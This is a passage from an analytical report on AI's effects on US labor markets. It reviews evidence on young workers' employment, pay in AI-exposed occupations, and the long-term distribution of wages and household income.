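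The timing also counts against pandemic over-hiring as an explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment then fell by 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the earlier rise, and that reversal was complete by November 2022, so it can't explain the decline that followed. The results also change little when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

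Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of weak junior hiring. Beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, which gives employers less reason to hire them, and many AI-exposed jobs are also easy to do remotely. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and still found a link with AI. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

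The disagreement may come from the data or from how each team defines a junior worker. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available, so remote work is probably part of the explanation, although it can't easily explain the bank tellers.

Of the three controls, education reduces the gap most, by half or more. With all three, the gap is no longer statistically significant in either set of firms. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, or the education control may remove part of AI's effect. The pattern also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, so a problem specific to graduates can't fully explain it.

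Another possible explanation is a general hiring slowdown. When employers neither hire nor fire much, people who already have jobs tend to keep them, while newcomers struggle to find work. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who start work later than others, so a slowdown could especially affect young people in these occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

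Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also compared occupations within the same firm. Earlier versions of their study led with these estimates, but in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they acknowledge that the estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data.

A February 2026 update found that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, when AI was more capable and more widely used. AI plausibly explains some of the decline since 2024 but little of the decline in 2022 and 2023.

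### Are the losers headed for the top fifth?

According to the top-20-percent thesis, the lower four fifths will lose from AI. If AI instead mostly hurts young graduates on their way to well-paid careers, the thesis is wrong about who loses. The evidence doesn't fully support either account.

Some of the people affected are graduates. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its recent graduates had entered. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, employment of the most exposed new graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points, and they also earned less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

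But many of those graduates were never likely to reach the top fifth. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the largest declines among graduates of mid-tier universities and smaller declines among graduates of elite ones. One possible reason is that mid-tier graduates cost nearly as much to hire as elite graduates but are less skilled.

The payroll study's "exposed" group is also far too broad to be a future elite, since it contains about 57 percent of the sample's workers aged 22 to 25. Even if everyone who will reach the top fifth of that age group started in an exposed occupation, they would make up only about 35 percent of the exposed group (20 of 57 percentage points). Customer service representatives, whose median pay is about $45,000, and software developers are among the clearest examples of the decline.

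Experience may protect workers without degrees from AI less than it protects graduates. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed work extends to people up to age 30.

Many low-paid occupations, however, have little exposure to AI, and young people's employment in them has generally grown. Employment of home health aides aged 22 to 25 has grown faster than that of older aides. This is the opposite of what the thesis predicts, at least for employment.

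The losses could still spread to workers in less skilled jobs if graduates who can't find professional work compete for those jobs. So far there is little sign of this. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and remains lower than in 2017.

The payroll records also don't show an elite pulling ahead. Experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, but their number has grown no faster than that of experienced workers in less exposed occupations. If AI is making workers in the exposed group richer, the gains would have to appear in their pay rather than in employment.

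## Pay in occupations exposed to AI

US studies have found little sign that AI is raising pay in the occupations most exposed to it. Most find that pay in these occupations has grown more slowly than elsewhere or at about the same rate, and their results differ on which workers have fallen behind.

### The Apollo study

The most widely reported estimate comes from Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that discloses it may hold positions in securities. Its economists Edlich and Slok matched 321 occupations to Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They tracked each occupation's average inflation-adjusted pay from 2015 to 2025, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. An occupation counts as high-exposure if people have used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. They compared pay in 2023–2025 with pay in 2015–2022, both in high-exposure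 occupations and in the rest.

They report that real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points slower in high-exposure occupations, with no significant effect on employment. That gap is the total since 2023, not an annual figure. They also made separate estimates for four groups of occupations, ranked by average pay before 2023.

| Occupations by average pay | Estimated effect of exposure on real pay | 95 percent range |
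|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −10.7% | −17% to −5% |
| Second quarter | −5.7% | −14% to +3% |
| Third quarter | −4.0% | −9% to 0% |
| Top quarter | −2.8% | −8% to +3% |

This partly resembles the top-20-percent thesis, because low-paid occupations lose the most. But the best-paid occupations don't gain. The evidence that they did better than the worst-paid is also weak, because the two estimates differ by 7.9 points with a margin of error of about 8. The study ranks occupations rather than individual workers, so a badly paid programmer counts as a high earner.

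### Eleven occupations

Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as high-exposure. They are computer programmers, customer service representatives, data entry keyers, medical records specialists, market research analysts, medical transcriptionists, nontechnical sales representatives, database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants. Customer service representatives make up almost half of the workers in this group.

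Dividing 11 occupations into four pay groups leaves an average of fewer than three in each. The lowest group probably contains only a few, such as data entry keyers and medical transcriptionists. If companies moved such work abroad or used older kinds of software to do it, the effect could look, in the study's results, like AI's effect on low-paid workers in general.

Edlich and Slok's most dramatic estimate, that exposure reduced service workers' real pay growth by 24.3 percent, has an even narrower basis. They mention waiters, police officers and childcare workers as examples of service jobs, but the only service occupation among the 11 is medical transcription. They advise caution about this result because of its small sample.

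The 6.7 percent figure may not be the gap between high-exposure and other occupations. Edlich and Slok report an estimate for blue-collar work, but none of the 11 high-exposure occupations is blue-collar, so they could not have compared high- and low-exposure blue-collar work. They could have obtained that estimate only by using the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of dividing occupations into high and low.

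If the main result was calculated the same way, 6.7 percent is the predicted pay difference between an occupation in which nobody uses Claude and one in which people use it for everything. No occupation has an exposure score above 0.75. The 11 high-exposure occupations average 0.63 and the others about 0.15, so the pay gap between the two groups would be about 3 percent.

Other figures in the study also suggest a smaller gap. The estimate drops to 1.9 percent when Edlich and Slok define high exposure as a score of at least 0.4 instead of 0.5, and to 1.7 percent when they use at least 0.6. Their appendix lists each occupation's change in real pay between 2022 and 2024. The change averaged −0.9 percent for the 11 occupations and +0.4 percent for all 321.

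Some low-paid workers in the high-exposure group did fairly well over those two years. Real pay rose 2.6 percent for customer service representatives and 3.2 percent for data entry keyers, while it fell 6.1 percent for programmers. Pay also rose in many other low-paid occupations, so customer service representatives may still have fallen behind comparable workers. Even so, Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) went too far in telling exposed workers that "you'll make less money". Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing $28 billion a year, and they consider this conservative, but that dollar figure would shrink by at least half if the true gap is 3 percent or less.

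The exposure score adds more uncertainty. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations generate 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but account for 3.4 percent of US employment. Yin and Ogut estimated AI's effect on employment using scores from consumer conversations and scores from business use of Claude, and got effects in opposite directions. When they reweighted the Claude scores to match the US workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93 percent. They didn't test pay, but Edlich and Slok's scores come from the same source.

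### The experience premium

Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022 across 205 occupations. He used Felten, Raj and Seamans's exposure score, which doesn't depend on who uses a particular chatbot. In the 10 percent of industries most exposed to AI, average weekly pay rose 8.5 percent before adjusting for inflation, compared with 7.5 percent nationally.

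Davis did find a difference when he took into account each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay. If a beginner earns $20 an hour and an experienced colleague earns $28, the premium is 40 percent, which is the median in his data. The premium is under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners, and over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts.

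In occupations with no experience premium, wages grew 0.28 percentage points a year more slowly for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure. At the median premium, exposure made almost no difference (−0.05 points). At the 90th percentile of premiums, wages grew about 0.2 points faster in more exposed occupations. These effects are small, since three years at −0.28 points would leave pay less than 1 percent lower.

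Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Davis thinks AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience, so in jobs where there is little to learn from experience, AI competes with experienced workers as well as new ones.

However, his results could also reflect a composition effect. Suppose an occupation has 20 beginners on $30 an hour and 80 experienced workers who earn more. If employers halve the number of beginners, the average wage rises even though nobody's pay has changed.

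| Experience premium | Experienced workers' pay | Average pay before | Average pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30 | $30.00 | $30.00 | 0% |
| 40% | $42 | $39.60 | $40.67 | +2.7% |
| 100% | $60 | $54.00 | $56.67 | +4.9% |

Average pay rises most where the premium is largest, which is the pattern Davis found. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study suggests that employers have cut back on hiring beginners in exposed occupations. That cutback can't explain why wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations where the premium is zero, but it could explain all of the apparent benefit to exposed occupations with high premiums.

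### Starting pay and seniority

Azar and colleagues found a clearer decline than Davis. They looked only at industries that do mostly office work, such as finance, information and professional services, and compared more and less exposed occupations within each industry. In the federal survey, pay in highly exposed occupations had fallen behind by 6.7 percent in 2024 and 4.9 percent in 2025, so the gap is not steadily widening.

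The size of the gap also depends on how occupations are weighted. Azar and colleagues give more weight to some occupations so that the exposed ones more closely resemble the less exposed ones. The average gap since ChatGPT's release is 4.6 percent with these weights and about 1.3 percent without them.

Data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects online résumés and job advertisements, show larger declines in pay for new jobs. By 2026, advertised pay had fallen 8.7 percent and starting pay 10.8 percent in highly exposed occupations, relative to barely exposed ones. The starting-pay figure is less direct because Revelio estimates most starting salaries from details such as job title, employer and location.

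Starting pay fell most for junior positions, by 7.5 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for mid-level ones. The 1.8 percent decline for senior positions could be due to chance. Age doesn't explain this pattern, because people over 40 in junior positions lost at least as much as younger ones. In *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites other research from IESE, a Spanish business school where two members of this team work, as finding the same pattern in a separate dataset. But that research also uses Revelio's records, so it isn't independent confirmation.

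Workers in highly exposed occupations also became 29 percent less likely to move directly to another employer. Those who stayed weren't more likely to end up out of work, but workers became less responsive to higher pay elsewhere. Azar and colleagues conclude that employers now have more power to hold down pay in exposed occupations. That lends some support to Lazarevski's objection that employers would keep part of the gains from AI.

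### Advertised pay by quarter

Revelio Labs' *The Wage Divide is Widening Again and AI May Be to Blame* (2025) reports that advertised salaries rose more than 30 percent in the top quarter of the pay distribution and about 10 percent in the bottom quarter between January 2023 and late 2025. In the bottom quarter, salaries also grew more slowly in occupations that had adopted more AI. This relationship was much weaker in the top quarter.

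Advertised pay differs from what people earn. It is what employers offer for new jobs, some of which may never be filled, and it leaves out the pay of people who already have jobs. The mix of advertised jobs also changes, which can raise average advertised pay even if no employer raises an offer. Suppose the top 25 of 100 advertised jobs consist of 20 at $100,000 and five at $200,000, for an average of $120,000. If ten more $200,000 jobs replace ten jobs from below the top 25, the average for the top 25 rises by a third, to $160,000.

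The mix of advertised jobs changed a lot. Revelio Labs also reports that demand for jobs paying over $100,000 grew by about 150 percent in two years, while demand for those paying $30,000 or less fell by more than half. In arts, design and entertainment, top-quarter salaries supposedly rose 53 percent in a single year. Hardly anyone in those occupations can have received such a raise, so most of the increase must come from changes in which jobs employers advertised or which advertisements stated a salary.

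Azar and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing advertisements for the same occupation, employer and city. That makes the decline they find in advertised pay more credible than the split between quarters, even though both use Revelio data.

### Comparisons at a single date

Studies that compare pay across occupations at one point in time can't show what AI has changed. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) found in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* that AI exposure was a minor positive predictor of pay, but professional jobs were well paid long before chatbots.

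*Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) estimates how much more people earn when AI could assist with their work and their part of the economy has adopted it. This premium is 19 times as large at the 90th percentile of pay as at the 10th, which appears to support a winner-take-all pattern.

The data, however, are for Colombia in 2024. The measure of AI adoption combines average income and education with the shares of workers in formal jobs and at large firms, and contains no information about AI. Since income helps determine which workers count as AI adopters, the method partly builds in a link between adoption and high pay. The paper also reports one central estimate inconsistently, as 0.014 in a table and 0.147 in the text. These percentile estimates therefore shouldn't count as evidence about American wages.

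### Pay gaps inside occupations

Most of these studies compare one occupation's pay with another's. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) instead compares people in the same occupation. It uses about 656,000 hourly wages that individuals reported to the Current Population Survey between 2018 and June 2026 to measure how much extra pay came with each year of schooling or experience, and whether that changed after ChatGPT's release. The most exposed quarter of the workforce includes software developers, lawyers and financial managers, and the least exposed quarter includes truck drivers and waiters.

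In the most exposed occupations, the extra pay for a year of schooling fell by about 7 percent. Someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague earned about 35 percent more before ChatGPT and would now earn about 32 percent more. The extra pay for schooling didn't change in the least exposed occupations.

Each additional year of experience became more valuable early in a career and less valuable after about 18 years. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe this as a shift in favor of less experienced workers, but that description applies to the raise they get from another year's experience, not to their starting pay. Their equation implies the following changes in pay in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed.

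| Worker in a highly exposed occupation | Implied change in pay |
|---|---|
| College graduate, no experience | about −6% |
| College graduate, 15 years' experience | about −3% |
| College graduate, 30 years' experience | about −4% |
| High school graduate, 15 years' experience | about −1% |

Beginners with degrees lose the most, which fits Azar and colleagues' results for junior positions. The pay gap between graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation narrows, while the gap between beginners and mid-career workers widens. If AI were mainly enriching a highly educated elite, one would expect the education gap to widen.

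The schooling result holds up better than the experience result. When exposure is measured with the score from Eloundou and colleagues, the schooling result is slightly smaller but still significant, while most of the early-career effect disappears. The late-career decline may have begun before ChatGPT. Employers may also have become more selective in hiring, in which case the beginners of 2026 aren't comparable with those of 2021.

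The survey's treatment of high pay is another difficulty. Until March 2023, it recorded all weekly pay above $2,884.61 as exactly that amount (top-coding). In April 2023, it began replacing very high pay with an average for top earners. Top-coding affects 11.5 percent of observations in the most exposed occupations and 0.7 percent in the least exposed. If researchers treat the recorded amounts as actual pay, most of the decline in schooling's value disappears. Levy Yeyati and colleagues instead treat top-coded pay as unknown but above the ceiling. They get nearly the same result when they apply the old ceiling to every year, so the change in the survey's rules doesn't explain the decline.

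But a lawyer whose pay rises from $4,000 to $8,000 a week is above the ceiling both times, so the study can't detect whether pay is growing faster for a few top earners than for everyone else. Azar and colleagues can't either, because they compare average starting pay at each level of seniority and leave out top executives. Chen and Meng's percentile ratios can't detect it either.

### Following the same workers

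Payroll records can show what happens to people who keep their jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that in ADP's records, employers have so far mainly adjusted employment rather than base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which make up much of top earners' pay in technology and finance, so the base pay data could omit large gains at the top.

The best evidence on individuals comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that the result also held for heavy users, people in early-career jobs and occupations with flexible pay. This makes it less likely that rigid Danish wage-setting hid an effect, or that losses for beginners canceled out gains for others. But two years may be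 too short for an effect on pay to appear.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Pay measure | Exposure measure | Period | Finding for exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edlich and Slok | Average pay by occupation | Claude usage | 2015–2025 | Slower growth, by a reported 6.7% but probably 3% or less |
| Davis | Pay by occupation | Overlap between AI and the abilities a job requires | Since fall 2022 | No overall link; worse where experience pays little |
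| Azar and colleagues, federal data | Median hourly pay by occupation and industry | Tasks AI could do or speed up | 2018–2025 | 4.9% behind by 2025 |
| Azar and colleagues, Revelio data | Advertised and starting pay | Tasks AI could do or speed up | 2018–June 2026 | 8.7% and 10.8% behind by 2026; junior positions lose most |
| Revelio Labs | Advertised pay | AI adoption by occupation | January 2023–late 2025 | Slower growth in low-paid jobs |
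| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Individuals' hourly pay | Overlap between AI and the abilities a job requires | 2018–June 2026 | Schooling pays less; beginners fall behind |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Base pay in payroll records | Tasks AI could do or speed up | 2021–June 2026 | Less adjustment in pay than in employment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard (Denmark) | Individuals' earnings | Surveyed chatbot adoption | Two years after ChatGPT | No average effect above 2% |

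The studies disagree partly because one measures pay in new jobs and another measures pay in all jobs. In the industries Azar and colleagues examined, about 16 percent of workers left their employer in a typical year before ChatGPT. If their replacements start on 10 percent less and nobody else's pay changes, average pay falls only 1.6 percent in the first year. Starting pay can therefore drop sharply while average pay changes little and people who stay in their jobs see no change. If starting pay stays low, average pay should gradually fall too.

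The results also depend on which occupations are compared. Davis compares occupations across the whole economy, so strong wage growth in an industry that employs many exposed workers can hide a decline in their pay relative to other occupations in that industry. Azar and colleagues remove such differences between industries. They also adjust for remote work, but their estimated decline in the federal data is larger without that adjustment, so remote work doesn't explain the disagreement.

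The studies also seem to disagree about whether low-paid or educated workers lose more. Edlich and Slok compare occupations and find the largest losses in low-paid ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare people in the same occupation and find larger losses for graduates. Both could be right if customer service representatives are falling behind other low-paid workers while the most educated lawyers and software developers are losing part of their pay advantage over colleagues. But Edlich and Slok's finding rests on a handful of occupations, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues draw on hundreds of thousands of individual wages.

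## How US wages and household incomes have been distributed

Any effect of AI on American incomes comes on top of older trends. The gap between high and low hourly pay widened for about 35 years, narrowed between roughly 2015 and 2023, and has hardly changed since. Gaps in household income haven't narrowed in the same way, mainly because the best-off households also receive income from businesses and investments.

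### Wage gaps since 1979

According to Katz, US wage inequality rose from 1980 to around 2015 and has narrowed modestly since then. The hourly wage series in the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* shows where in the distribution these changes happened. Its figures imply the following percentile ratios.

| Year | P90/P10 | P90/P50 | P50/P10 |
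|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 3.47 | 1.99 | 1.74 |
| 1987 | 4.48 | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| 2000 | 4.40 | 2.25 | 1.96 |
| 2015 | 4.81 | 2.49 | 1.93 |
| 2019 | 4.75 | 2.50 | 1.90 |
| 2023 | 4.44 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 2025 | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.76 |

Since 2015, P90/P10 has reversed more than a quarter of its earlier rise, entirely because the lowest-paid workers have gained on the middle. P50/P10 is almost back at its 1979 level, but P90/P50 has stayed at about 2.5 for a decade.

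Three years after ChatGPT's release, the ratio of 90th-percentile pay to median pay (P90/P50) wasn't rising. It should have been if AI were enriching the top fifth through their pay at everyone else's expense. Between 2022 and 2025, real pay grew by 6.2 percent at the 10th percentile, 3.3 percent at the 50th and 2.6 percent at the 90th. Most of the 10th percentile's extra growth came in 2023, and pay at all three percentiles rose by about 2 percent over the following two years. These figures don't rule out large gains for a few people far above the 90th percentile.

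### Why low pay rose after the pandemic

*The Unexpected Compression* (2023), by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, gives the best-known explanation for the narrowing. Low-wage employers can normally underpay workers because few leave for slightly better pay. When the economy reopened, employers were short of staff, and young workers without degrees began quitting for better-paying jobs much more readily. The lowest-paying employers then had to raise wages or lose their workers. In support of this, the economists found that low wages grew faster in states with tighter labor markets.

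The Economic Policy Institute gives a similar account and cites later work by Dube, who found that the pattern remained after controlling for changes in workers' age, education and gender. So the narrowing isn't just the result of low-paid people losing their jobs and dropping out of the wage data.

How much low-paid workers gained depends on whether one measures in percentages or dollars. The Cleveland Fed's *Dollars and Cents* (2026) converted full-time workers' weekly earnings to an hourly rate.

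| Percentile | Real gain, 2015 to 2020 | Real gain, early 2020 to fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | $1.71 (14.0%) | $1.34 (9.7%) |
| 25th | $1.90 (11.4%) | $1.49 (8.0%) |
| 50th | $2.41 (9.5%) | $1.75 (6.3%) |
| 75th | $3.92 (9.7%) | $2.51 (5.7%) |
| 90th | $7.46 (12.2%) | $3.09 (4.5%) |

After 2020, pay grew twice as fast at the 10th percentile as at the 90th, but the increase for a 40-hour week was $54 at the 10th percentile and $124 at the 90th. Growth was slower than before the pandemic at every percentile, and the relative gap narrowed in these data because growth slowed much more at the top than at the bottom. The Economic Policy Institute's series, which includes part-time workers and starts a year earlier, shows a larger rise at the 10th percentile, of 15 percent between 2019 and 2025.

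Both sets of figures use the same inflation rate for everyone. The Cleveland Fed notes that prices rose faster than average for the poorer 40 percent of households from 2022 to 2024, so the true gains at the bottom were probably smaller than the figures show.

### When low-paid workers lost their lead

Low-paid workers' raises stopped outpacing other people's somewhere between 2023 and 2025. The date depends on the measure.

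Data on full-time weekly earnings give the earliest date for low-wage growth falling behind the median. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, found that growth at the 10th percentile fell below growth at the median in 2023 and was still lower in the third quarter of 2025. Growth also slowed at the top, so the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile earnings stayed roughly flat, below its levels of the 2010s. In the Economic Policy Institute's hourly data, pay was still growing faster at the 10th percentile than at the median in 2024. In 2025, real pay fell 0.3 percent at the 10th percentile and rose 0.8 percent at the median. The largest gain that year was 1.9 percent, at the 40th percentile, while the 90th gained 0.4 percent.

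The Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) instead compares the same people's wages a year apart and reports the median raise. In November, Fortune (2025) covered an analysis of the tracker by Apollo's Torsten Slok, who wrote that low-wage workers had fallen behind over the previous year. Raises for the lowest-paid quarter had slowed from a peak of 7.5 percent in 2022 to about 3.5 percent. By December, according to Fortune, the highest-paid quarter was getting raises of about 4.5 percent, about one point more than the lowest-paid quarter.

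That gap may since have shrunk. In *Lower-Wage Workers Lost Their Raise Lead*, Poleg independently made a similar calculation and found wage growth of 3.5 percent for the lowest-paid quarter and 4.0 percent for the highest in June 2026. Consumer prices rose 3.9 percent in the year to that spring, so the typical low-paid worker's real wage fell slightly and the typical high-paid worker's stayed roughly the same. The Chicago Fed's *Topcoding and Measuring Wage Growth* (2026) found that real growth in median pay turned negative for the lowest quarter in late 2024 and for the other three by early 2026.

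The Chicago Fed's study also explains why some charts seem to show high earners' pay growing much faster than other workers' pay. Average real pay in the top quarter appeared to grow by as much as 17 percent a year in late 2024, but much of that apparent growth came from a change in how the survey records very high pay.

Bank of America's customer records fit the top-20-percent thesis better. Bloomberg Law's *Pandemic Trend Flips as US High Earners See Strongest Wage Gains* (2025) reports that wages rose 3.7 percent in higher-income households and 1 percent in lower-income ones in the year to the fall of 2025, tying for the widest gap since 2016. The data track wages deposited in bank accounts, so they also reflect cuts in hours and lost jobs. But they cover only one bank's customers, and low earners can lose hours for many reasons unrelated to AI.

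The newest federal data suggest the opposite. The table uses weekly earnings of full-time workers from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) and its release from a year earlier.

| Percentile | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change | Change after 3.5% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $616 | $634 | +2.9% | −0.6% |
| 25th | $818 | $849 | +3.8% | +0.3% |
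| 50th | $1,214 | $1,232 | +1.5% | −1.9% |
| 75th | $1,898 | $1,908 | +0.5% | −2.9% |
| 90th | $2,903 | $2,919 | +0.6% | −2.8% |

Pay fell furthest behind inflation in the upper half of the pay distribution. Before adjusting for inflation, median pay rose 0.5 percent in management and professional occupations, compared with 3.5 percent in office and administrative support.

Single quarters are too noisy to show that low-paid workers have regained their lead. Three months earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported median pay rising 4.6 percent, faster than prices. The 10th percentile could also have risen because some of the lowest-paid people stopped working full time.

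Real median pay for full-time workers was only about 2 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, according to the Bureau's seasonally adjusted figures.

### Household income by fifth

Household income is much less equal than hourly pay, because it also depends on how many people in a household work, how many hours they work and what they own. According to the Census Bureau, the top fifth of households received about 52 percent of all household income in 2024 and the bottom fifth about 3 percent. The average household in the top fifth had about 17 times the income of the average household in the bottom fifth. The top fifth's share has been rising for decades, with an especially sharp jump in the 1990s, as the blog Conversable Economist (2025) points out. Part of that jump came from a change in how the survey recorded high incomes.

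In 2024, real income at the 90th percentile rose 4.2 percent, while the changes at the 10th and 50th percentiles were too small to distinguish from chance, according to the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States*. In 2025, median income grew faster than income at the top, rising 2.6 percent to a record $87,460, while income at the 90th percentile rose 1.7 percent to $261,300, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*. Income at the 10th percentile slipped to just over $20,000.

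In 2025 the poorest households fell behind, and the ratio of income at the 90th percentile to income at the 10th (P90/P10) rose from 12.7 to a little over 13, still below the 2021 record of 13.5. The typical household gained slightly on the affluent one, with P90/P50 falling from about 3.01 to 2.99. Whether inequality rose that year therefore depends on which households are compared.

Over the two years, income rose about 6 percent at the 90th percentile and 4 percent at the median. The median figure assumes growth of 1.3 percent in 2024, an estimate from the Economic Policy Institute's *EPI economists react to 2024 Census data on income and poverty* (2025). Both groups gained, but the gap between them widened, as in future A in the first section's table.

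The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national accounts, uses a broader definition of income that includes benefits such as Medicaid. The Washington research organization Equitable Growth (2026) summarized the bureau's estimates of real income growth for 2025.

| Households | Real income growth, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.5% |
| Middle three fifths combined | 2.7% |
| Top fifth | 2.0% |
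| All | 2.1% |

These estimates contradict the thesis in two ways, at least for one year. Every group's income grew, and the top fifth's grew slightly more slowly than average, so its share of total income must have fallen by about a tenth of a percentage point. The poorest fifth had the slowest growth, but the three fifths above it had faster growth than the top fifth.

These growth rates are slightly inconsistent, however. If the top fifth receives about half of all income, growth of 2.0 percent at the top and 2.7 percent in the middle would produce total growth of about 2.3 percent rather than 2.1. A bigger reason for caution is that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) calls the 2025 figures experimental, because it lacks most of the household data for that year. It uses machine learning to predict each fifth's income from national totals, based on their past relationship. If AI has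 started to change who receives a given type of income, this method could miss the change until the tax records arrive.

### The top 1 percent and the rest of the top fifth

The Bureau of Economic Analysis has fuller data for the years up to 2024, and Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* (2026) divides households into the top 10 percent, the next 40 percent and the bottom half. Between 2000 and 2024, the top 10 percent's share of income rose by 2.1 percentage points, matching its highest level in the series. The bottom half's share rose by 0.3 points, while the share of the next 40 percent fell by 2.4 points.

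The lower half of the top fifth, between the 80th and 90th percentiles, falls in the group that lost share. The averages can't show whether these households lost share or only those below them did. But the data give no sign that the top fifth has been pulling away from other households as a single group.

This series also shows how household incomes could stay so unequal while wage gaps narrowed. From 2019 to 2024, wages in the bottom 90 percent of households grew about half a percentage point a year faster than they had in 2000–2019, and wages in the top 10 percent grew about 0.7 points a year more slowly. But the top group's interest and dividend income grew nearly 4 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, and its private business income grew 2.7 percent a year, while business income for the next 40 percent of households shrank. The top 10 percent's income share was 0.4 points higher in 2024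 than in 2019.

Wages are also concentrated at the very top. The Economic Policy Institute's *Inequality in annual earnings worsens in 2021* uses Social Security records, which include pay that household surveys miss.

| Workers, ranked by annual wages | Share of all wages, 1979 | Share of all wages, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Next 9 percent | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| Bottom 90 percent | 69.8% | 58.6% |

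The top 1 percent gained almost two thirds of the share that the bottom 90 percent lost. In 2021, real wages rose 9.4 percent for the top 1 percent and 18.5 percent for the top 0.1 percent, but fell for the rest of the top tenth and for the bottom 90 percent. Wage growth that year, before ChatGPT was released, was close to a pure winner-take-all pattern.

Top pay seems to have fallen after 2021. The institute put the top 1 percent's cumulative wage growth since 1979 at 206 percent in 2021 and 182 percent in 2023. That implies their wages fell about 8 percent, though a change in the institute's inflation adjustment could account for some of this. Much of top pay is bonuses and company shares, so it can swing by several percent with the stock market. A surge in the top 1 percent's wages during an AI stock boom therefore wouldn't by itself show that AI had made them more productive.

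### The dispute over top incomes

Economists don't agree on how much of the country's income the top 1 percent receives. In *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that its share before taxes had risen from about 11 percent in 1980 to about 20 percent in 2014. In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), Gerald Auten and David Splinter found a rise of only four or five percentage points, to about 14 percent in 2019. After taxes and government benefits, they found that the share had changed little since the 1960s.

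Both teams start from tax returns, which cover only around 60 percent of national income. Researchers have to make assumptions about who receives the rest, which includes employer health insurance, untaxed retirement income and income people hide from the tax authorities.

The top 1 percent's share of business income depends on who has the income that goes unreported. Suppose tax returns show $100 billion of business income, half of which belongs to the top 1 percent, and another $50 billion goes unreported. If everyone hides income in proportion to what they report, the top 1 percent has $25 billion of the unreported income and 50 percent of the total. If the top 1 percent has only a fifth of the unreported income, or $10 billion, its share of the total is 40 percent.

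Piketty, Saez and Zucman's approach is closer to the first assumption. Auten and Splinter rely on random tax audits, which find a lot of hidden income among people who report modest amounts. Piketty and his colleagues reply that ordinary audits miss income the rich hide in sophisticated ways, such as through offshore accounts and layers of partnerships. Both points are plausible, and neither side can observe the missing income directly.

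The after-tax results also depend on how researchers divide up spending on things like defense and schools, which is part of national income but which nobody receives as cash. Dividing it equally per person makes incomes look more equal than dividing it in proportion to each person's income.

The dispute affects how fast researchers should expect the top 1 percent's share to grow without AI. Piketty, Saez and Zucman's estimates imply that it rose by about a quarter of a percentage point a year on average, while Auten and Splinter's imply about a tenth. A one-point rise over four years of widespread AI use would match the average pace under the first set of estimates but be more than twice the average under the second.

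The two teams also disagree about everyone else's income. Piketty and his colleagues found that the bottom half's average income before taxes and benefits had stagnated since 1980. Auten and Splinter found real gains for all income groups once they counted taxes and benefits. Researchers therefore don't agree on whether most Americans were losing ground or gaining more slowly, even in the decades before AI.

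### Bargaining power, schooling and the job market

Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute blame weak wage growth on employers' power rather than technology. They trace that power to policy decisions, including those behind the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage.

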